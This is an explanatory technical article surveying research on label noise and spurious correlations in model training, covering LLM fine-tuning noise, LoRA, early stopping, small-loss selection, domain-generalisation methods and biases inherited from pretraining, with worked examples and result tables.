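*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong responses in SFT demonstrations with typing and grammatical errors in prompts. The experiments use three models that are small or old by current standards, and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. The table shows accuracy on the review task when 40% of training examples contained errors.

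| Model | No added errors | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

Only the wrong labels did much harm. A review with typing errors is still paired with the right response, and because the developers masked the prompt, the errors added nothing to the loss directly. When the label is wrong, the model learns to predict the wrong response. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Qwen2's score for answering questions fell from 68.0 to 49.7 when 40% of the training answers were wrong, but rose slightly to 69.6 with typing errors.

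A noise rate of 40% is also more serious here than in the digit experiment, because there are only two labels. The correct label appears on 60% of examples and the wrong one on 40%, and at a noise rate of 50% the labels would contain no information.

The figures are weak evidence that larger models resist noise better, because some of them are irregular. Llama-2 scored 95.1% on reviews when 30% of the training labels were wrong, higher than with no wrong labels, and it answered questions much better after training with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. The errors were also random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT, an older language model, coped with artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the example.

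The same study looked for where in the network the damage occurred by comparing each layer of a model trained on noisy data with the same layer of a model trained on clean data. The early layers were usually almost identical. The differences were largest in the layers with the most information about the task, mostly the later ones. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, changed little. The larger differences in later layers fit what happened in the addition model, where the last layer overrode the correct answer. But a difference between layers does not prove that the wrong labels are stored there. Only Du and colleagues tested that by changing the activations.

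### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory. They freeze each pretrained d × k weight matrix and train a correction to it, which is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, where the rank r is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 trains 12,288.

A model with fewer adjustable parameters should have less room to memorise exceptions. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that an adapter cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) training examples. For the rank-8 example, this limit is 12,224. The limit is only a rough guide for classifiers, because the theorem concerns exact outputs, whereas a classifier just has to give the labelled class the highest score.

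Steele then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. Adapters of every rank fitted clean labels almost perfectly. With many wrong labels, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit the whole training set even after 50 epochs, but those of rank 32 and 64 nearly could when 40% of the labels were wrong. The two phases also appeared at rank 8, where the loss on correct labels fell first and the loss on wrong labels stayed level before falling too. Memorisation began earlier at higher ranks.

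These results compare adapters with one another, and Steele did not test full fine-tuning. The evidence on that comparison is mixed:

- *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports 75.5% accuracy for full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 73.9% for LoRA when 40% of the review labels were wrong, so LoRA gave no protection.
- The same paper cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found adapters and similar methods generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.
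- Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA greatly reduced memorisation, but they measured whether a model reproduces text from its training data, which is a different problem from fitting wrong labels.

A low rank probably helps most when training is long enough for a fully fine-tuned model to memorise the wrong labels. If training ends earlier, limiting the model's capacity makes little difference, because even a fully fine-tuned model would have memorised few of them.

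### Early stopping

If the network learns the rule first, developers can stop training before it memorises the exceptions. Han and colleagues prove that stopping at the end of the first phase gives a very low test error in their setting. They cannot predict when that phase will end, so developers need a signal during training that shows when to stop.

Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training because it keeps falling as the network memorises wrong labels. In the digit experiment, stopping when the loss levelled off gave test accuracy 12 to 65 percentage points lower than at the best epoch, depending on the noise rate. This was hardly better than training to the end.

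Accuracy on held-out data works much better, even if the held-out labels are just as noisy. With ten classes and a uniform noise rate ρ, a model's expected score on noisy labels is (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)/9, where a is its true accuracy. This rises with a as long as ρ is below 0.9, so the best model still gets the highest score on average. With 1,000 noisy held-out images, Baygorrea and Gomes lost no more than 2 points. But the differences between models' scores shrink as noise increases. At ρ = 0.8, a gain of 10 points in true accuracy raises the noisy score by only 1.1 points, and the loss grew to 3.8 points with 500 images.

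Another rule, Label Wave, needs no held-out data. It counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when this number first reaches a minimum. The number rises again once the network starts to memorise. In its best configuration, Label Wave lost at most 1.1 points.

All these methods require the network to learn the right rule first. In the modular addition task, early stopping would end training before the network could add new pairs. Held-out labels can also be misleading if they contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, because a model that has learned those errors scores higher.

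### Small-loss selection

Developers can continue training on the examples that are probably labelled correctly instead of stopping. At the end of the first phase, a mislabelled example has a high loss because the network predicts its true class. Small-loss selection keeps the examples with low losses and drops or relabels the rest. In the setting that Han and colleagues analyse, a loss threshold of log 2, which corresponds to a margin of zero, perfectly separates the correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled ones.

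Mislabelled images are easier to identify by their loss early in training. Baygorrea and Gomes compared randomly chosen pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image. When losses were averaged over the first 10 epochs, the mislabelled image had the higher loss in 99.9% of pairs with 20% wrong labels and 97.7% with 80%. When losses were averaged over 50 epochs, the figure for 80% wrong labels fell to 72.2%, because by then the network had memorised many of the wrong labels and their losses were low.

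Developers also have to decide how many examples to keep, which usually requires an estimate of the noise rate. If 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the developers assume 30%, they discard at least 1,000 correct ones. These are likely to be unusual or difficult examples because small-loss methods, as Wang and colleagues point out, struggle to tell examples near the boundary between two classes from mislabelled ones. Their method, ChronoSelect, keeps a compressed history of the predictions for each example. It treats an example as mislabelled if its loss has not fallen steadily, and as a boundary case if the loss has fallen but the model makes different predictions for two versions of the image.

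Selecting examples does not always improve accuracy. In Steele's experiments on the news task with 30% wrong labels, ordinary LoRA training and Co-Teaching, which selects examples by their loss, both reached 91.5% accuracy. DivideMix, which also treats suspect examples as unlabelled, reached 89.0%, though Steele did little to tune it.

Selection also fails when the network does not learn the correct labels before the wrong ones. If the errors follow a rule that the network learns in the first phase, their losses are low from the start. In the modular addition task, the wrong labels reach a low loss first, so selecting examples early in training would favour them over the correct ones.

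## How wrong labels strengthen spurious features and weaken generalisation

Wrong labels can push a model towards a spurious feature even when they are spread evenly over the data. With clean labels, a model that uses the core feature has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the minority group. When some labels are wrong, both models have to memorise wrongly labelled examples, so the core feature loses part of its advantage.

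### Counting the exceptions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples from two classes, and a spurious feature agrees with the true label in 900 of them. With clean labels, the core rule has no exceptions and the spurious rule has 100. Suppose 25% of the labels in each group are then flipped at random.

| Examples | Number | Label fits the core rule | Label fits the spurious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 675 | yes | yes |
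| Majority, wrong label | 225 | no | no |
| Minority, correct label | 75 | yes | no |
| Minority, wrong label | 25 | no | yes |

The core rule now has 250 exceptions and the spurious rule has 300. In general, for n examples with minority share λ and noise rate ρ, the core rule has ρn exceptions and the spurious rule has (λ + (1 − 2λ)ρ)n. Qiao and Low derive these counts in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) and use them to explain which rule a model learns.

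The spurious rule now has only 20% more exceptions than the core rule, so the core rule's relative advantage nearly disappears, while its absolute advantage falls by half, from 100 exceptions to 50. Qiao and Low's argument depends on the absolute difference, so the ratio exaggerates the effect.

They analyse a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few core and spurious features and thousands of random details. With more details than examples, the classifier can fit any set of labels. Among the solutions that do, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest squared norm, which is the sum of the squared weights. Each memorised exception adds roughly the same amount, C, to this sum, because the random details of different examples hardly overlap. The weights on the core or spurious feature also add to the sum.

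The spurious rule therefore has the smaller norm if the core feature itself adds at least λ(1 − 2ρ)nC more to the norm than the spurious feature does. In the example, this threshold is 100C with clean labels and 50C with 25% noise. Suppose the core feature adds 70C more. Counting only this difference and the norm needed to fit exceptions, the core rule totals 70C with clean labels and the spurious rule totals 100C. With noise, the core rule totals 70C + 250C = 320C and the spurious rule totals 300C, so the spurious rule now has the smaller norm.

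This theorem compares two pure rules, but a real model can mix them, and Qiao and Low note that a mixture may have a smaller norm than either. The theorem therefore shows why training might not end at the core rule, but it doesn't show that the model will ignore the core feature. It also assumes that the core feature separates the true classes perfectly.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a minority group of 1%, a classifier trained on clean labels was almost perfect on new minority examples. Adding label noise raised its error on the minority group much more than on the majority group. Larger datasets reduced the error on both groups, as expected from the formula, in which the core rule's advantage grows with n. With unlimited data, random noise below 50% would not change which rule is best.

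### Domain-generalisation algorithms against ordinary training

Domain-generalisation algorithms train on several domains and discourage rules that work in only some of them. Memorised examples are exceptions of this kind, so these algorithms might also resist label noise. Qiao and Low compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with four alternatives:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when rescaling the model's outputs would change the loss in a domain.
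- V-REx penalises differences in loss between domains.
- GroupDRO concentrates on the domain with the highest loss.
- Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples and ignores domains.

The IRM penalty makes isolated examples hard to memorise. For a single example, let z be the output in favour of the training label and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability the model gives that label. The penalty is cz²(1 − p)², where c is a weight that usually has to exceed 100 for good results. The penalty is zero at z = 0, peaks near z = 1.28 and then falls. With c = 100, the peak is about 7.8, whereas fitting the example completely lowers the ordinary loss by only 0.69. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by many examples get past this peak. In practice IRM applies the penalty to a whole domain at once, so the single-example calculation is only a guide.

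With V-REx, by contrast, the updates start to raise a domain's loss again once it falls far enough below the average across domains, which can undo memorisation in that domain.

The main test used coloured handwritten digits, with one class for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Without noise, all five methods scored about 97%. The table shows the scores with noise, alongside results on two benchmarks of more realistic images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each score is an average over tests on a style left out of training.

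| Method | Digits, 10% noise | Digits, 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted (digits, 25%) | Waterbirds worst group, 10% noise | PACS, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% | 64.6% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 82.3% | 24.7% | 77.7% | 61.8% | 75.2% |
| GroupDRO | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| V-REx | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 66.6% | 73.5% |
| IRM | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 63.3% | 71.0% |

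On the digits, IRM and V-REx fitted fewer wrong labels and did much better at 25% noise. But that setting is harsher than the counting example, because the spurious feature, colour, had become the better predictor: it still predicted 85% of the noisy training labels on average, while the digit's shape predicted only 75%. The 10% column is closer to the counting example, because shape was still the better predictor. At that noise level, the gap between ordinary training and IRM was about 9 points.

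The advantage did not carry over to the other benchmarks. On Waterbirds, V-REx beat ordinary training by 2 points and IRM did slightly worse. On PACS, both did worse than ordinary training. Fish, another domain-generalisation algorithm, scored only 37.7% on the digits at 25% noise but 77.0% on PACS, higher than any method in the table. So resistance to noise on the digits poorly predicted accuracy in new domains.

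Qiao and Low offer three explanations:

- The models for realistic images were pretrained, so they needed less training and had less time to memorise. With 25% noise, ordinary training fitted 35.1% of the wrong labels in this version of Waterbirds, less than half the share for the digits.
- The spurious feature may not be much simpler than the core feature. In celebrity portraits, for example, gender may be harder to detect than blond hair.
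- The training domains may be too similar. The strength of the spurious correlation differed by 10 points between the digit domains but by less than 2 points between the Waterbirds domains, which gave IRM and V-REx little to work with.

The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. When Qiao and Low treated the four Waterbirds groups as separate domains, ordinary training fitted 58.4% of the wrong labels. They tried only 20 combinations of settings per run, and their GroupDRO results on clean Waterbirds were well below published ones, so a better search could change the ranking.

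Later work has not settled the matter. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), most domain-generalisation methods beat ordinary training on PACS with 25% of labels flipped, though some did worse on cartoons and sketches. ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 82.4%. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, found that existing methods still lost accuracy as noise increased. Their method aligns image features with text descriptions of the classes, which adds information that noisy labels cannot corrupt, and they report better results than earlier methods.

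### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Developers often choose the model with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because across many datasets models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this relation can reverse when a model fits noisy labels completely and the data contain a spurious feature.

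They first trained networks of different widths on coloured digits until each fitted every training label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower out-of-distribution accuracy when there was more.

The second experiment used about 400 pretrained networks, trained to identify what satellite images showed. In 90% of the training images, the type of object and the region of the world followed a fixed pairing. The OOD test used images from a later period. When half the training labels were noisy and the networks fitted all of them, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions. With clean labels, they rose together despite the spurious correlation. With noisy labels but no spurious correlation, they were almost unrelated. The reversal on these images therefore required both noisy labels and the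 spurious correlation.

Networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels again showed the usual positive relation, though it was weaker than with clean labels. Some of these runs stopped early, while others used stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or narrower networks. The result supports stopping training before the model fits the noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early.

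Sanyal and colleagues prove that a similar failure can occur in a linear classifier. Some of its inputs determine the label, and the rest are nuisance features, which do not. Moving to a new domain changes only the nuisance features. The proof has three conditions:

- The classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Memorising wrong labels tends to create such weights, because the features that determine the true label can't fit the wrong ones.
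- The change of domain shifts these features against their weights by at least a on average.
- The classifier's outputs are not too large, so that a shift of this size can reverse them.

The shift then reverses a positive prediction with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τa − b/k)²/(2σ²M²), b is the largest positive output, and σ measures how much the shift varies between inputs. If the classifier gives each of 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1, and each feature shifts by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the output falls by 2.5 on average. With b = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shift reverses at least 98.9% of positive predictions.

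The second condition is the hardest to meet. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues used the trained weights to move each nuisance feature in the direction that would do harm. When they made the shift nearly unrelated to the weights, ID and OOD accuracy rose together again. There is no reason to expect a new hospital to differ from the old ones in exactly the random details that a model has memorised. A spurious feature makes a harmful shift more likely, because the model already depends on it and the new domain may weaken or reverse the correlation, as happened with the colours.

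This also helps explain why results on larger datasets seem to conflict. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise and used more nuisance features to do so. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data helped the minority group. The test examples in that simulation contained new random details that did not oppose the memorised ones. Whether more noisy data helps may therefore depend on how the new domain differs from the training domain.

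ID accuracy can also mislead when labels are clean, as with the classifier that used only the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that learning a spurious feature can lower the error on ID test data, but not when the core and spurious features vary independently. In the satellite experiment, a spurious correlation with clean labels was not enough to reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy, so how much ID accuracy misleads depends on the data.

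### Why cleaning can remove the wrong examples

Removing wrong labels before training should prevent these problems, but a common way of finding them, looking for examples with high loss, also picks out the minority group. Suppose a model has learned to use only the background. Its loss is high on a correctly labelled land bird over water, because it predicts "waterbird". Its loss is also high on a land bird in a forest with the wrong label "waterbird", because it predicts "land bird". In both cases the label disagrees with the background, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the label is wrong.

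Small-loss selection would remove 300 of the 1,000 examples in the first table because the model gives them a high loss. Of these, 225 have wrong labels and 75 are correctly labelled minority examples. Removing them would cut the noise rate from 25% to 3.6%, but the spurious feature would agree with every label in the remaining 700 examples. The 25 wrong labels that remain are all in the minority group, where the flip made the label match the spurious feature.

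Giving the high-loss examples extra weight, as Just Train Twice does, has the opposite problem, because three-quarters of them are mislabelled. Counting each one about 2.3 times would make the spurious feature useless for predicting the label, but it would also lower the core feature's agreement with the labels from 75% to 61%. Above a weight of about 4.3, the core feature would disagree with the labels more often than it agreed.

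*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* supports this account with a theorem for very wide networks. If the spurious feature is strong and common enough, then for a period early in training every majority example has an expected loss below log 2 and every minority example has one above it. A wrong label that disagrees with the model's prediction also gives a loss above log 2, because the margin is negative. A developer therefore can't tell from a loss above log 2 whether the example belongs to the minority or has a wrong label.

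Training for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the model may memorise both kinds of example. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a network's accuracy on minority training examples can depend on a small share of its neurons. The network fits those examples but does badly on new ones from the same group.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this confusion matters by flipping labels at random in Waterbirds and measuring worst-group accuracy. The accuracy of AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains the last layer, fell from 88.3% with no added noise to 52.9% with 30% noise. GroupDRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it had group labels for the training images. Unequal group sizes make the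 problem worse. The largest group has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56, so flipping 10% of labels mislabels about 350 images in the largest group, six times the number of images in the smallest.

Correcting labels by comparing similar images works better, but it can also fail. KNN-RAD, which uses the labels of an image's nearest neighbours, kept 68.9% worst-group accuracy with 30% random noise. When Jo and colleagues put all the wrong labels in the minority groups and raised the noise rate there from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most minority labels match the background instead of the bird, so a mislabelled image's neighbours are likely to have the same label.

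The POTER method compares each training image with minority-group validation images that have the same label, and gives it more weight if the features are similar. A land bird mislabelled "waterbird" tends to look unlike real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. POTER kept 85.3% accuracy with 30% random label noise and 78.3% when 60% of the minority labels were wrong. However, it needs a representative validation set with reliable class and group labels, information developers often lack.

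Cleaning methods can also misclassify most of a domain as noise. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) applied a cleaning method called UNICON to VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. UNICON took most of the examples it classed as clean from one collection and classed most of another, SUN09, as noise. Adding it to a strong domain-generalisation method lowered OOD accuracy from 87.7% to 82.8%. Selecting the same share of images from every collection recovered most of the loss, but accuracy was still lower than without cleaning. On microscope images of cells, by contrast, adding UNICON raised OOD accuracy from 41.5% to 43.3%.

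Their alternative compares each high-loss image with typical examples of each class from other domains. This makes the comparison depend less on spurious features, because two photographs may look alike only in colour or background, while a photograph and a sketch of a lion share little except the lion. The method raised OOD accuracy to 88.6% on VLCS and 47.3% on the cell images. It still relies on low-loss images to choose the typical examples, so it could fail if every training domain contains the same spurious feature.

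## What a model inherits from pretraining

Fine-tuning changes only the parts of a pretrained model that affect its loss on the new data. Features learned in pretraining, whether spurious or useful, can therefore survive if nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts them.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

In a linear classifier, fine-tuning leaves a pretrained weight unchanged if the input value it multiplies is zero in every fine-tuning example. This is because the classifier's output is a weighted sum of the input values, so the logistic-loss gradient for one example is the input multiplied by a single number. More generally, fine-tuning cannot move the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs.

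*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves that gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at the weights w* + Pw₀. Here w₀ is the vector of pretrained weights, Pw₀ is the part of w₀ perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs, and w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, so it doesn't cover data that the classifier can separate perfectly.

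Suppose a classifier has pretrained weights of 2.0 on a bird's shape, 0.5 on the background and 3.0 on a yellow square in the corner. The fine-tuning photographs vary in shape and background, but none has a square. Fine-tuning moves the first two weights to the values that best fit these photographs, regardless of where they started, but leaves the third at 3.0. If a later photograph contains a square, the square may determine the prediction.

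By the same reasoning, good pretrained weights do not stop a classifier from learning a spurious feature in the fine-tuning data. If 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, the classifier still learns to use the background. Deep networks are not linear, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the theorem is only a guide to how these networks behave.

### Spurious features that survive fine-tuning

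Salman, Jain and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result. After fine-tuning the model on other datasets, they measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the model misclassify it. They also tried more natural spurious features. The table shows whether each feature still affected the model after fine-tuning.

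| Spurious feature from pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer retrained | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | no squares | yes | yes, but less |
| Yellow square on dogs | squares spread evenly over the classes | yes, but less | no |
| People, who appeared with dogs but not with cats | no people | yes | yes |
| Gender, as a sign of age | women only, half of them old | yes | yes |
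| Yellow circle, as a sign of a tennis ball | small images with no tennis-ball class | yes | yes |

Salman and colleagues created or strengthened the correlations in the first four rows, but the tennis-ball correlation is already in ImageNet. Pasting a yellow circle onto test images skewed the predictions of the fine-tuned models but not those of a model trained from scratch on the same small images. How often the yellow square appeared in pretraining did not predict how strongly it affected the fine-tuned model, so even a rare correlation can carry over.

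In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to recognise gender in celebrity portraits and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 portraits to detect one of 11 further attributes, and compared how often the networks wrongly reported it for women and for men. The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the controls for seven of the attributes, but it was more biased for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

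Networks inherited more bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to recognise than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely correlated with gender.

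Wang and Russakovsky also reduced the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and the false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points without making the network worse at detecting the attribute. Raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points but slightly worsened performance. Giving existing images more weight, instead of collecting new ones, also helped, but less. Some of the original 46-point gap came from the fine-tuning data, which also linked the attribute to men, so these figures do not measure how much *inherited* bias the change removed.

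Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between the two papers to the layers that Salman and colleagues froze. This explains the second row of the table, where the effect of the square disappeared only when all the layers could change, but not the third and fourth rows, where the bias remained after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for those two rows contained no people, or no men, and so had no examples that conflicted with what the model had learned about them.

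Removing an inherited feature therefore seems to require enough fine-tuning data in which the feature appears with different labels, and training that can change the layers that detect it. Retraining only the last layer helped on Waterbirds, but it cannot change what the earlier layers compute. Salman and colleagues found that it left the link between gender and age in place even when the new data contained equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. A developer who doesn't know about a feature is also unlikely to collect the data needed to remove it.

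### Newer evidence from vision models

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network pretrained on ImageNet that has 144 attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of an image contributes. On chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the text that hospitals stamp in the corner. They counted an X-ray as affected if the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. Of 200 X-rays, 61.5% were affected before fine-tuning, 61.0% after fine-tuning the last two layers, and 62.5% after fine-tuning all of them. Digitally removing the text increased the head's attention to the lungs by about half in the affected X-rays and hardly changed it in the others.

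Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned on only 200 images, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on larger hospital datasets. They also argue that the text remained a useful predictor of the diagnosis during fine-tuning. If so, nothing in the data trained the network not to use it. The head may also simply respond to any sharp contrast near the edge of an image, which would be harmless in everyday photographs.

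It is also unclear whether the head affects diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled it in a classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling three suspect heads changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with the classifier making little use of the text.

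Vision encoders are networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other models to use. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that they retain traces, invisible to people, of how an image was compressed and which camera took it. The paper attributes this to correlations in the pretraining data. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so camera settings help to predict the caption.

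To test this explanation, they assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed each image using its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. As p increased, the compression setting became easier to identify from the network's features, and differences in compression interfered more with object recognition. Camera make and aperture also became easier to identify from the features, although the experiment had not linked them to the classes. Natural correlations had the same effect. Among three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, the set with the strongest link between camera settings and topics produced the encoder whose recognition suffered most from camera differences.

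Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale during pretraining greatly reduced this sensitivity. A linear layer trained after pretraining to hide the compression settings also reduced it, including the sensitivity to camera traces. These tests used frozen features, so they don't show how much of the sensitivity full fine-tuning would remove. They are most relevant to developers who train a small classifier on an encoder they leave unchanged.

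### Inherited biases in language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases, many of which amount to sensitivity to irrelevant details in a prompt. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and another first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The score, from −1 to 1, reflects how far the extra detail moves the answer.

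Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds made only a small difference.

Yet many of the biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo went from 0.04 after pretraining to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Pretraining may have determined which biases fine-tuning could bring out, in which case both stages contributed to them. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining data and model design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. All four models are small by current standards.

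*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) added a correlation between certain family names and personal attributes to a language model's training data. As the correlation became stronger, the model gave more false answers that matched it, and gave them confidently. Fine-tuning the model to decline questions it could not answer, a common remedy, stopped working when the correlation was strong. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty inside the model also failed to identify these false answers. The paper reports that spurious correlations cause similar difficulties for detection methods in state-of-the-art models.

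### When pretraining protects

Pretraining helps most when inputs are unlike anything in a model's fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with 78 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 that other developers had pretrained on different data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among the models trained from scratch, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on a new test set. They measured the benefit of pretraining as the amount by which a pretrained model's accuracy on the new test set exceeded that prediction.

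On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs much like the originals, no pretrained model beat the prediction by more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained models did much better than predicted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made their own changes to the images. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints absent from training, but gave almost no benefit when a colour tint matched the class in training but not in testing. This agrees with the theorem that pretraining matters only for inputs that the fine-tuning data do not cover.

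As a rule of thumb, pretraining improves domain generalisation but does not correct spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data. It can still reduce the data needed to correct them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour from 64 balanced examples, and it was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The pretrained model could already handle varied faces, so the new data only needed to be free of a link between hair colour and gender.

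The protection depends on what the pretraining data cover. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognise household objects from around the world, using 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. Pretraining on ImageNet gave 8.4% accuracy on that collection, and pretraining on a more diverse dataset gave 13.1%. Raising the diverse share of the fine-tuning images to 20% helped more than changing the pretraining dataset, and brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%.

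The rule of thumb has at least one exception. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch mostly followed a shortcut in which only dark cats counted as cats, while one pretrained on ImageNet mostly followed the true labels. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had features for telling them apart. According to the kernel account, those features had become easier to use than colour.

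However, pretraining on similar objects does not always prevent a model from relying on the background. ImageNet also contains many birds, but on Waterbirds the pretrained network recognised 92.7% of waterbirds on water and only 47.2% of those on land. Pretraining probably protects against a spurious feature only when it makes the task's core feature easier to use. Fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features.

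### Wrong labels in pretraining data

The effect of label noise in pretraining is less obvious because developers usually discard the layer that predicted the noisy labels and keep the features beneath it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 networks with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. They replaced class labels at random for ImageNet and swapped captions between images for CLIP, a method that learns to match images with captions. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer on correctly labelled data.

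On 14 in-distribution (ID) tasks, networks pretrained with 5% or 10% label noise did better on average than those pretrained on clean labels, while more noise made them worse. On out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches, any noise lowered accuracy. ID accuracy can therefore again be a poor guide to OOD accuracy.

*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a larger network, ViT-B/16, and more tasks. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled ImageNet images directly after pretraining. The last column shows the score of a ResNet-50 later adapted to outline objects in photographs.

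| Wrong labels in pretraining | ResNet-50, class labels | ViT-B/16, class labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B/16, captions | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 32.6% | 45.4% | 32.2 |
| 5% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 30.9% | 44.1% | 32.7 |
| 10% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 32.4 |
| 20% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 27.7% | 40.5% | 32.0 |
| 30% | 73.1% | 68.1% | 26.5% | 38.6% | 31.4 |

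Noise always lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but 5% noise slightly improved performance on the later task. The same pattern appeared when the noise affected only some classes, although less noise was enough to hurt performance on tasks related to those classes.

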